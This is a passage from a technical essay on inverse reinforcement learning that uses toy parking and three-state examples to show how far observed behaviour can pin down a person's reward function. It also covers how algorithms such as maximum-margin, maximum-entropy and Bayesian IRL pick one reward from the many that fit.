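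This ambiguity doesn't matter for a machine that only has to act optimally in the same environment, because every reward function in the set has the same optimal actions as the true one.

### Ruling out zero

A learner who knows that the person shows every optimal action can reject the zero reward function if any action is missing from the policy.

The learner gains very little from this. Suppose again that the reward depends only on the state. Now going right implies θ(C) > θ(B) instead of θ(C) ≥ θ(B), so the learner can discard the rewards with θ(C) = θ(B), including zero and all other constant rewards. These take up no volume, so half the box of candidate rewards remains, including the rival (1, 0, 0.5).

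In a footnote to *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) mention a more troublesome candidate, which gives the person 0 for each action they take and −1 for any other. This is the construction above with Ψ = 0 and every penalty equal to 1. It fits any behaviour, and it makes all other actions strictly worse, so it passes the test that zero fails. But we can learn from it only that the driver likes doing what they do, not whether they avoid the tight bay out of courtesy or for some other reason.

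The assumption that the person shows every optimal action is demanding. Skalse and colleagues consider the consequences mild if it is false and the aim is to act well in the same environment. The learner may avoid an action that was just as good as the person's, but it won't mistake a worse action for an optimal one. Without the assumption, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits every policy, so we can no longer sort rewards into separate groups according to the policy they produce.

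The theorem also assumes that the way a person chooses between equally good actions carries no further information about their reward function. Otherwise, someone could in principle encode their entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability with which they pick one of two tied actions. A learner with the exact policy would then also have the reward function, even without knowing how to decode it. This is unrealistic, but the theorem would be false without the assumption.

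### What the reward depends on

Rewards on full transitions allow one more change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. It raises the reward for one next state and lowers it for another, while keeping the average reward for each state and action the same.

The earlier action "toss" leads from A to B or C with equal probability. The true reward function gives 0 if the toss ends in B and 0.8 if it ends in C, an average of 0.4. A reward function that gives 10 for B and −9.2 for C has the same average. A person decides before knowing how the toss will turn out, so the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Redistribution also covers impossible transitions. Going right from A never leads to B, so the reward for that transition has a weight of zero in the average and could be any number.

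This ambiguity is experimental. If the toss led to B 60 per cent of the time, its average reward would be 0.32 under the true reward and 2.32 under the altered one. (Skalse and colleagues use this fact to prove a theorem about transfer between environments, and they show that redistribution and shaping are the only ambiguities left when people are soft-optimal.)

If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. Shaping remains possible in full when the environment is deterministic, because the action then determines the next state, but carrying the shaped reward into another environment is no longer safe. For example, the penalty of 8 for going left from A belongs to the action "left" if it is a state–action reward, but to the step from A to B, whichever action causes it, if it is a transition reward. If someone swaps the two actions so that left leads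 to C, a person who likes C will go left, while a person averse to the action "left" will go right. Shaping that is only representational for transition rewards can thus create experimental ambiguity for state–action rewards.

If rewards depend only on the state the agent arrives in, most shaping is impossible. The potential Φ(C) = 1 adds 0.9 to the reward for the step from A into C and −0.1 to the reward for each later step. All these steps arrive in C, so shaping would have to add the same amount to each. In the three-state environment, only a constant Φ meets this requirement.

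The learner can therefore draw different conclusions from the same demonstration, depending on the kind of reward it considers. With state rewards, going right shows that C is at least as good as B. The two wider kinds don't support that conclusion, because the reward with a gain in B and a loss in C is also consistent with going right.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state would let a learner infer more, but the assumption is substantive because the person may also care how they get there. A driver who dislikes the tight bay may mind being in it, or may only mind manoeuvring into it. When the aim is to specify a task, Skalse and colleagues regard the choice as usually a formality, because one can add extra states that record how the person arrived. A learner's data may not include those states.

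### States the person never visits

A learner who sees only trajectories knows the optimal actions only in the states that the person visits. Skalse and colleagues extend their result to this case using the same construction, except that in unvisited states the learner may designate any one or more actions as optimal.

Lazzati and colleagues point out that a machine trained on such a reward may choose differently from the person in states the person never visits, but the machine never reaches those states while the environment stays the same.

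The rewards in those states are almost unconstrained. Suppose that each step in B gives a reward of 1,000. A person who went left would then collect a discounted total of 9,000 after arriving, compared with 8 for going right under the true reward. To keep going right optimal, the reward for the step from A to B must be below −8,992. Skalse and colleagues describe this as compensation, meaning that rewards in unvisited states can vary greatly, but the rewards for leaving the visited states may have to offset them.

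State rewards can't include this kind of penalty for entering B, because arriving in B gives the same reward as staying there. The learner can therefore conclude that B is no better than C, even though it never sees the person in B. But B could be worse than C by any amount. If θ(C) = 0.8, then θ(B) could be 0.79 or −1,000. A driver who finds the tight bay slightly inconvenient and one who dreads it will both drive past it every day.

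## Does it help that people make mistakes?

Real drivers are less consistent than that. Someone who finds the tight bay slightly inconvenient will probably pull into it now and then, while someone who dreads it almost never will. How often a driver lapses could therefore show how strongly they prefer the roomy bay, which a record of only optimal choices can't. This works if the learner already knows what pattern the lapses follow, though even then the behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. If the learner must infer both the pattern and the reward, the behaviour is consistent with every reward function.

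### Choosing better actions more often

The pattern that most papers assume is the soft-optimal policy. Let θ(s, a) be the reward that the person collects on taking action a in state s, and let values be discounted totals, without the factor 1 − γ. A soft-optimal person takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), summed over all actions b in s.

Every action has a nonzero probability, and the positive number λ sets how noisy the choices are. With λ close to zero, the person nearly always takes the best action, and with a very large λ they take all actions about equally often.

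Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the sum, and taking logarithms then gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ log[π(a | s)/π(b | s)].

An optimal choice shows only which of the two values is larger, but these frequencies also show by how much. Suppose the person in A goes right 80 per cent of the time and left 20 per cent, and λ = 1. Going right is then worth log 4, or 1.39, more than going left. If the frequencies were 51 and 49 per cent, the difference would be only 0.04.

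The driver's discounted totals are 9 for the lane and 5 for the tight bay, so with λ = 1 the driver would pull into the tight bay about one day in 56. If the reward there were 0.8 a step instead of 0.5, they would do so on 27 per cent of days, and if it were −1, about once in 180 million days. Choice frequencies therefore distinguish mild preferences well, but no realistic amount of data will show how strong a strong aversion is.

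In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Their measure of error counts changes in the reward very little if they hardly affect behaviour, so the result doesn't contradict the figure of 180 million days for the driver.

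The learner also has to know λ. Doubling λ and every reward leaves all the choice probabilities the same, so a learner who doesn't know λ can recover the reward only up to its scale.

To calculate Q, we need to say what the person expects of their own future choices. In the version that Cao and colleagues analyse, the person maximises their reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices. Entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), is 0 for someone who always does the same thing in a state and highest for someone who takes all actions equally often. The best policy for such a person is the one above, with

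V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) and Q(s, a) = θ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

where E averages over the next state s′.

### One free number for each state

With this V, the policy simplifies to π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ). Taking logarithms, substituting for Q and solving for the reward gives

θ(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The learner knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy does not restrict V. For any function v of the states, substituting v for V in this formula gives the only reward function that has v as its value function and produces the observed policy.

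To see why, we can choose any v and compute θ from the formula. Then θ(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). If we substitute this for Q(s, a) in the equation for V, the right-hand side becomes v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s). The probabilities add up to 1, so the logarithm is 0 and the right-hand side equals v(s), which means that v solves the equation.

No other function does. Suppose V also solves it, and let g be the largest value of V − v over all states. After one step V − v is at most g, and discounting multiplies this by γ, so V − v is at most γg in the present state. This holds for every state, so g ≤ γg. Since γ is below 1, g can't be positive, which means V never exceeds v. The same argument with V and v swapped shows that v never exceeds V, so the two are equal.

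With n states and k actions, the learner must find nk rewards. The policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n values remain free. In the environment with ten states and four actions, the learner has 30 numbers from which to find 40 rewards. When the person was strictly optimal, the demonstration determined none of the 40, since the 30 penalties for untaken actions could have any positive size. With this model of mistakes, the learner can compute the penalty for every action, −λ log π(a | s). The ten values that remain free are the potentials of potential shaping.

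We can apply the formula to the three-state example with λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and the 80–20 split in A. Left and right do the same thing in B and C, so we assume the person chooses each half the time there. All four reward functions in the table produce this behaviour.

| Reward function | Going right from A | Going left from A | Each step in B | Each step in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 everywhere | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
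| v(C) = 5, v = 0 elsewhere | −4.72 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.19 |
| Likes the act of going right from A | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes being in C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

In the first row, each reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. It is the soft-optimal counterpart of the reward function that assigns 0 to whatever people do and −1 to anything else.

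Raising v(C) to 5 adds 0.5 to the reward for every step in C and subtracts 4.5 from the reward for going right. These changes cancel, as in any potential shaping, so the person still goes right 80 per cent of the time, even though the immediate reward for doing so is now much lower than for going left.

The zero reward function no longer fits, because someone with no preferences would go left as often as right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also point out that if the learner has the right model of the mistakes, any reward function it infers will agree with the true one on the order of all the policies in that environment, not just on which is best. A machine could then choose the better of two bad options, as long as the environment stayed the same.

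### Mistakes, or reasons the observer can't see

Economists derived the same formula without assuming any mistakes. In the dynamic discrete choice model that John Rust introduced in 1987, people always take the best action, but their reward for action a is θ(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random shock that only they can see. A new shock is drawn for each action at every step. For example, a driver may pull into the tight bay one morning because they are carrying something heavy, and the choice will look random to an observer who doesn't know that.

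If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale λ, the soft-optimal formula gives exactly the probability that action a has the highest total. Kang proves that the two models have the same equations for Q and the same policy, so we can't tell which is true from any record of states and actions.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because a careless driver would be better off if a machine always steered them away from the tight bay, but a driver with something heavy in the car would not. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' reading because it isn't clear to them why people should care how random their own choices are. They also note that the convenient form of the shocks is restrictive, since it rules out, for example, a hidden reason that lasts for several days, such as a sprained ankle.

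Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that choice probabilities determine the reward in this model only up to one free function of the state. Cao and colleagues published the result for entropy-regularized reinforcement learning in 2021. In 2026, Kang, and separately Rawat and Rust, restated it in the terms of both economics and reinforcement learning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend such results to infinite sets of states and actions.

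Economists usually remove the freedom by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state, the anchor action. Applied to this action, a₀, the formula for θ rearranges to

V(s) = θ(s, a₀) − λ log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′)], with s′ following a₀.

Only V is unknown here, and the equation has a single solution. With V in hand, the learner can compute every other reward.

Suppose the learner in the three-state example assumes that going left has a reward of 0 in every state. The equation then gives V(B) = V(C) = 6.93 and V(A) = 7.85, and the inferred reward is the third row of the table, in which the person likes the act of going right. If the person actually likes being in C, as in the fourth row, going left in C has a reward of 0.15 and the assumption is false. The learner could not detect this from the data, because both rows fit perfectly.

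Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", but they are considering different uses. Some reward function with the anchor at zero can explain any behaviour in the observed environment, so the assumption excludes no behaviour there. However, it selects one of the many reward functions that explain the behaviour, and these lead to different predictions once the environment changes.

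An anchor is easier to defend when one action ends the activity. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers who pay for serial fiction chapter by chapter. Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who gives up the serial gets nothing more from it, and use this assumption to separate enjoyment of the present chapter from the hope of better ones later.

### When one environment is enough

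The learner can do without an anchor in two cases. The first is when people face a deadline. Suppose the third and fourth people in the table each face the choice in A with only one decision left before everything ends. The person who likes going right still does so 80 per cent of the time. The person who likes being in C has no time left to enjoy it, so they go left and right equally often. With two decisions left, the same person goes right 53 per cent of the time, and this rises towards 80 per cent as the deadline gets further away. The learner can therefore separate immediate rewards from later ones by comparing choices made at different distances from a deadline, which it can never do using only choices made without one.

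The general argument works backwards from the deadline, assuming that the reward function stays the same throughout and that the learner knows what, if anything, the person receives then. The frequencies at the last decision determine θ except for one unknown number v(s) for each state. The value equation also holds at every earlier time and for every action, so the learner can apply it along any sequence of actions from the starting state. Each sequence gives one linear equation for v, whose coefficients are the discounted numbers of visits to each state.

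Kuno Kim and colleagues published a result of this kind in 2021 for deterministic environments. Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions and expressed it as a linear algebra test. The test uses a list of discounted visits for each possible sequence of actions. If there are as many linearly independent lists as states, and the person could be in any state at the last decision, θ is identifiable up to an added constant. If there are fewer linearly independent lists than states, θ is not identifiable up to an added constant.

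They illustrate the test with a different three-state environment, in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. Over seven steps without discounting, a person who starts in A might visit A, B and C 3, 2 and 2 times, or 3, 3 and 1 times, or 4, 3 and 0 times. None of these lists is a weighted sum of the other two, so one environment is enough.

Identification fails in the original left-or-right environment because nobody can return to A. If all the records start there at the same distance from the deadline, they never include the choice at A with less time left. Identification also fails if people are always in one group of states at even steps and in another at odd steps, whatever they do. A bonus for being in the first group then can't influence any decision, so the learner can't detect it.

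The other case is a reward that ignores the action. If θ depends only on the state where the person makes the choice, then going left and going right from A have the same immediate reward, and the whole difference of 1.39 must come from what follows:

1.39 = 0.9 × [V(C) − V(B)].

So V(C) − V(B) = 1.54, and since people stay in B and C forever, each step in C must be worth 0.15 more than a step in B. If people always acted optimally, the learner could conclude only that C was at least as good as B. The liking for C is the only one of the four reward functions in the table that is still possible.

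The learner still cannot determine the reward in A, as with optimal behaviour. Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Two states are linked if a person could reach them from the same state by different actions. When transitions are deterministic, or random but with enough variety among the actions, the learner can determine a state reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. In the example, B and C are linked through A, but no state leads to A. If C had an action that led back to A, A and C would be linked through C, and the links would connect all the states.

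The learner can partly check whether a state reward is plausible. Both actions in C have the same effect, so under any state reward the person must take them equally often. If they went left in C 70 per cent of the time, no state reward could explain it. But someone who just likes going right from A would also pass this check, and the learner would wrongly conclude that they like being in C.

### When the pattern is unknown

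In all these results the learner knows how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function θ paired with a planner p. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner knows the policy π perfectly and looks for a pair with p(θ) = π.

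Any reward function fits the observed policy π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Also, if the pair (p, θ) fits, so does (−p, −θ). The planner −p treats every reward as its opposite, so the two reversals cancel and the policy is the same. For example, a driver who takes the lane every day may be a competent planner who cares about the neighbours, or may want to block the neighbours in but always choose what they like least.

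We can see this in the soft-optimal formula by making λ negative. A person with λ = −1 takes worse actions more often than better ones. With v = 0, the 80–20 split in A then gives rewards of 0.22 for going right and 1.61 for going left. The same behaviour now implies that the person would be better off going left.

Observing other environments doesn't help, since the reversed pair produces the same behavior as the original in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat this as a third kind of ambiguity, beyond the representational and experimental kinds that Amin and Singh distinguished. Acting under this ambiguity is also dangerous. They use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, its loss under some reward function that fits the behavior is at least half of the worst possible loss.

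The usual way to choose among many explanations is to prefer simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Given a program for any planner and reward function that fit the policy π, one short added instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, produces π. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than π.

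Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. Given π, a short program can specify a planner that always returns π and pair it with the zero reward function. Another can assign a reward of 1 to every action in π and 0 to all others, and pair this with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both parts of the true pair adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity doesn't help distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

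Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that in some language the true pair would be the shortest of all. Their proof requires a language in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code. A language designed to favour the true pair would need to have the answer built into it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture. They give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would have to include the size of every such effect. They add that judgements of what is rational differ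 between cultures, and that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The argument is plausible, though it would be hard to make precise without first defining the true pair. The result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on this argument, because even if the true pair were the simplest of all, its reverse would be almost as simple.

### How much does the learner have to assume?

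People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about wants and rationality that they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and suggest that a learner might need only a few of them.

If we assume only that people generally do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random, we can rule out a perverse planner and a person with no preferences. But someone who gets a reward of 1 for each thing they do and 0 for anything else fully satisfies this assumption. To exclude that person, we also need an assumption about what people can plausibly care about.

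Some researchers try to show that apparent biases are sensible ways of saving mental effort, which would make the planner predictable. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult, and they object that the approach treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

Others put particular biases into the model by hand. Skalse and Abate (2024) review several attempts in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them especially impatient about the near future, and Singh and colleagues modelled people who are sensitive to risk. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in one step and the reward in another, but met serious practical difficulties. Each method adds an assumption or extra information about the planner, so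 none of this work refutes Armstrong and Mindermann.

### What a wrong pattern does to the answer

Any model of human choice that a learner assumes will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in each of the standard models still let the learner infer a good enough reward. They use two criteria for this. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

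The assumption that people are strictly optimal tolerates no error by either standard. Boltzmann rationality does best. It is a variant of the soft-optimal policy in which Q is the ordinary optimal value, as if the person expected to make no mistakes later. It meets the lower standard for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact frequencies. By the higher standard, both Boltzmann rationality and the entropy model tolerate only a wrong λ.

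The two soft models aren't interchangeable. Suppose B offers 20 actions that all do the same thing, and C offers only one. Each step in C has a reward of 0.8, everything else has a reward of 0, and λ = 1. For someone who values entropy, the choice among 20 actions adds log 20, about 3, to the value of every step in B. They will nearly always go left from A, although going right earns more reward. A learner who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that going left is better.

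Both models need the correct discount factor. In the left-or-right example, suppose the person's γ is 0.9 but the learner believes it is 0.5, and of all the rewards that seem to fit, the learner happens to pick the one with v(C) = −5 and v = 0 elsewhere. The reward is then 2.28 for going right from A and −3.19 for each step in C. With this reward and the correct γ of 0.9, going right is worth about −26 in total and going left about −8, so a machine that maximises the total goes left. If the learner had used the correct γ, the machine would have gone right for every choice of v.

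Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects any model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, except where actions don't change what happens next. They prove a similar theorem for wrong transition probabilities. They find the result for the discount factor γ surprising, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. Knowing more about the reward can help. For instance, if the learner knows that only one transition has any reward, γ no longer affects which policies are optimal, and an error in γ does no harm by the lower standard.

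These theorems require exact agreement. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct γ would give a nearly correct answer. Their 2024 sensitivity study replaces exact agreement with a distance between reward functions, which is zero when two functions rank all policies the same way. They conclude that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

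That describes what can happen, but better models may still help in practice. In 2021, Chan and colleagues tested inference with a range of models from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate report that in these tests, too, a wrong model could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model came closer to the truth.

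## How do algorithms choose one reward, and what does the choice assume?

Even when a learner has the right model of a person's mistakes, many rewards fit the demonstrations, and a machine usually needs just one to plan. Every algorithm that returns a single reward from one environment therefore adds its own rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

### The widest gap

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that most clearly separates the person's policy from worse ones. As The Gradient explains, their linear programme takes the gap in each state between the person's action and the next best one, and adds up the gaps. Larger rewards would widen the gaps without limit, so the programme also caps the size of each reward. Finally, it subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours explanations in which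 only a few states matter. (This λ has nothing to do with the noise in a soft-optimal policy.)

With a cap of 1, the programme maximises

Σ min [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹θ](s) − λ Σ |θ(s)|.

Both sums run over the states, and the minimum runs over the actions a that the person didn't take. The reward must also make π optimal.

In the left-or-right example, the person has a real choice only in A, so with γ = 0.9 the programme maximises

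10θ(C) − 10θ(B) − λ(|θ(A)| + |θ(B)| + |θ(C)|).

Raising θ(C) by one unit changes the objective by 10 − λ, and so does lowering θ(B) by one unit. Moving θ(A) away from 0 only reduces the objective. For any λ between 0 and 10, the programme therefore returns (0, −1, 1). When λ is above 10, it returns the zero reward function, the explanation that Ng and Russell wanted to avoid.

This answer depends only on the person having gone right, so people with rewards (0.32, 0, 0.8) and (1, 0, 0.5) both get (0, −1, 1), which puts A halfway between B and C. That is roughly right for the first person and badly wrong for the second, who likes A best. Someone who finds C only slightly better than B also gets the biggest difference between them the cap allows.

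In the parking example, λ even changes what the driver appears to prefer. The programme maximises θ(lane) + 9θ(roomy bay) − 10θ(tight bay), minus the penalty.

| Penalty λ | Lane | Roomy bay | Tight bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Between 1 and 9 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Between 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first driver likes the lane as much as the roomy bay, while the third only wants to avoid the tight bay. All the drivers take the lane, so the data give no basis for choosing λ.

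Small details of the rule also affect which reward is chosen. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add up the gaps to all the untaken actions, instead of using only the gap to the next best. The two versions are the same when there are only two actions. But if the person in A could also toss a coin between B and C, the programme would switch to the zero reward function at λ = 5 with the next-best gap and at λ = 15 with the sum.

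Economists might defend the maximum-margin rule as maximising opportunity cost, the advantage of what a person chose over what they gave up. This suits an expert for whom every alternative would be a serious mistake, but it exaggerates the preferences of anyone who chose between two similar options. Lazzati and Metelli regard the rule as a heuristic justified mainly for imitation, where the aim is to reproduce the behaviour rather than explain it.

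### The most even spread of paths

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) starts from a different ambiguity. Many distributions over paths can have the same average features as the demonstrations, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it favours no path over another beyond what matching those averages requires. In a deterministic environment, that distribution gives each path a probability proportional to exp(the path's total reward), so paths with equal totals are equally likely.

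The algorithm finds the weights by comparing the feature totals in the demonstrations with those the model predicts, and adjusting each weight by the difference. Once the totals match, the learner performs as well as the demonstrator in that environment, whatever the true weights are.

The rule gives a unique distribution over paths, but not always a unique reward. Suppose the person in A goes right 80 per cent of the time, each path lasts ten steps after that choice, and the features count visits to each state. The model fits if 10θ(C) − 10θ(B) = log 4, so C must be worth about 0.14 more per step than B. Every path visits A exactly once in both the data and the model, so the algorithm leaves θ(A) at its starting value. If the search starts from zero and takes ordinary gradient steps, it ends at (0, −0.07, 0.07), a scaled-down copy of the linear programme's answer.

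If the person always goes right, no finite reward fits exactly. The difference between C and B keeps growing until the programmer stops the search or adds a penalty on large weights.

Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat the person as myopic, caring only about immediate reward. These methods calculate a trajectory's probability by multiplying its transition probabilities by exp(the sum of its rewards), then dividing by a single constant so that the probabilities of all trajectories sum to 1. The result matches the behavior of a soft-optimal person who discounts the future if the value function is the same in every state. In that case, it doesn't matter to the person where an action leads, and the reward for the action is log π(a | s).

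This reward fits the behaviour, but it attributes the whole preference for right over left to the act itself. If the person wanted to be in C and someone swapped the effects of the two actions, a learner using this reward would choose the wrong action.

The criticism applies less to Ziebart and colleagues' own application, which treats trips as deterministic and undiscounted, with a known destination. There, the probability of an action depends on the total rewards of all the paths that begin with it, so the modelled drivers do look ahead.

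For that application, Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network with more than 300,000 states and described each road by 22 features, such as its speed limit and the turns leading to it. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their starts and destinations. On average, 78.8 per cent of the predicted distance matched the driver's route, compared with 77.7 per cent for the best competing method and 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

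These results show that the method predicts routes a little better than the other methods, but not that it can recover preferences from a fixed environment, because the taxis made thousands of different trips. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers weigh roads the same way wherever they are going, which let them learn one set of weights from many decision problems. They also had to find only 22 weights, not a separate reward for each road.

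### Letting a prior decide

Bayesian methods make their extra assumption explicit. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions set before any data are observed. It assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the optimal action value and α measures how reliably the person chooses high-value actions. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed actions gives the posterior, up to a constant.

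The prior alone decides between rewards that make the observed actions equally probable, and two reasonable priors can favour opposite answers. For example, the true reward (0.32, 0, 0.8) and the false reward (1, 0, 0.8) differ only in A, which affects left and right equally, so under this model they produce exactly the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian prior when most states have negligible rewards. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it makes the true reward six times as probable as the false one. For planning problems with a few valuable goals, they suggest a Beta prior, which favours rewards near the top and bottom of the range. If we round rewards to the nearest 0.01, this prior makes the false reward nearly seven times as probable as the true one.

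When the prior treats the states independently, what the learner believes about θ(A) at the end is exactly what it believed at the start.

Ramachandran and Amir turn the posterior into one reward by taking its mean. They prove that planning with the mean reward gives the lowest expected loss, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. They also prove that, with a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, their sampling algorithm gets close to the posterior in a reasonable number of steps. Both guarantees are about the posterior, so neither corrects a misleading prior.

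A learner starts with a uniform prior over rewards from −1 to 1, assumes the person is strictly optimal, and sees them go right. This rules out half of the possible rewards, and the mean of the rest is (0, −1/3, 1/3), which again has the same shape as the linear programme's answer. All three methods agree because they treat positive and negative rewards alike and the observation gives no information about A, so they place A in the middle. Their agreement therefore doesn't confirm that the answer is right.

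Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and on imperfect agents. It came much closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. In simulated adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, a prior that encoded this relation did even better. A good prior adds information that has to come from somewhere other than the demonstrations.

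Choi and Kim show in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that the posterior mean reward can make an action optimal that the person never takes. Their example has five states in a row, where one action tends to move the person to the right and the other returns them to the first state. The first state has a reward of 0.1, the last has a reward of 1, and the person always tries to move right. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean makes returning the optimal action in the first state.

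If the learner assumes strict optimality, any average of rewards that fit the behavior also fits it. Ramachandran and Amir's model allows for mistakes, so it also gives some weight to rewards under which the person made mistakes, and these can pull the average out of the feasible set. Choi and Kim therefore prefer the MAP estimate, the single most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir had objected that this estimate is unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks.

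Many older rules are also MAP estimates. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's programme for a fully known policy corresponds to a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Choi and Kim show that several other methods are MAP estimates too, including maximum entropy, which corresponds to a uniform prior over the weights.

Choi and Kim then compared methods on a 24-by-24 grid with 36 regions, each with its own reward weight. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution and gave the learner ten short trajectories at a time.

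| Method | Prior | Error in the weights | Value lost by acting on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward | True Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Most probable reward | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Posterior mean | True Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Posterior mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Maximum entropy | Uniform | 6.05 | 0.33 |

Replacing the true prior with a uniform one made the error in the most probable reward five times as large but barely changed how well a machine could perform by acting on that reward. The true weight vector had a typical length of about 1.9, so guessing zero for every region would have produced a smaller error than using the uniform prior or maximum entropy. Some of the error may be only a harmless difference in units. Even so, good performance in the training environment is poor evidence that a learner has found the person's reward.

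The inferred reward also depends on the model of how people choose. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir's model splits the probability at each junction, so the separate route gets a half and the others a quarter each. A driver who uses all three equally often is indifferent between them under Ziebart and colleagues' model, but slightly averse to the separate route under Ramachandran and Amir's.

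### Reporting the whole set

A learner can also estimate the whole feasible set instead of choosing one reward, an approach that Metelli, Lazzati and their co-authors have studied since 2021. The learner estimates the policy and the transition probabilities, then substitutes them into the formula that produces every reward in the set from one free number per state and a penalty for each untaken action.

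The set is certain to contain the true reward if the model of behaviour is right and the estimates are exact. With limited data, the learner can widen the set to allow for errors. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) derives the necessary margin for soft-optimal people. If the learner has seen 1,000 choices in A, 20 per cent of them to the left, it can estimate log π(left) to within about 0.27 with 95 per cent confidence. After 100,000 choices, the margin is about 0.02.

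The set shows which predictions are safe. Every reward that fits the person's choice to go right implies that they would pick C over B in any new environment that offered a direct choice between them. If the new choice is between staying in A and staying in C, some rewards in the set favor A and others favor C, so the learner can use the set to detect that it can't predict that choice.

A machine that has to act without knowing which reward in the set is true can plan with any one of them. Lazzati and Metelli call this a "best-case" method, because it works well if the chosen reward is the true one. In an earlier 2025 paper, they proposed a worst-case rule, which picks the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest. For the choice between A and C, with rewards from −1 to 1, either option could be worse than the other by as much as 2 a step. The worst-case policy therefore chooses each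 with equal probability, which limits the expected loss to 1 a step.

This cautious rule also has to assume bounds on the rewards. Without them, the possible loss can be infinite whatever the machine does. Lazzati and Metelli admit that it isn't clear what bias the choice of bounds introduces, and that the calculation is generally hard.

### Averaging the set

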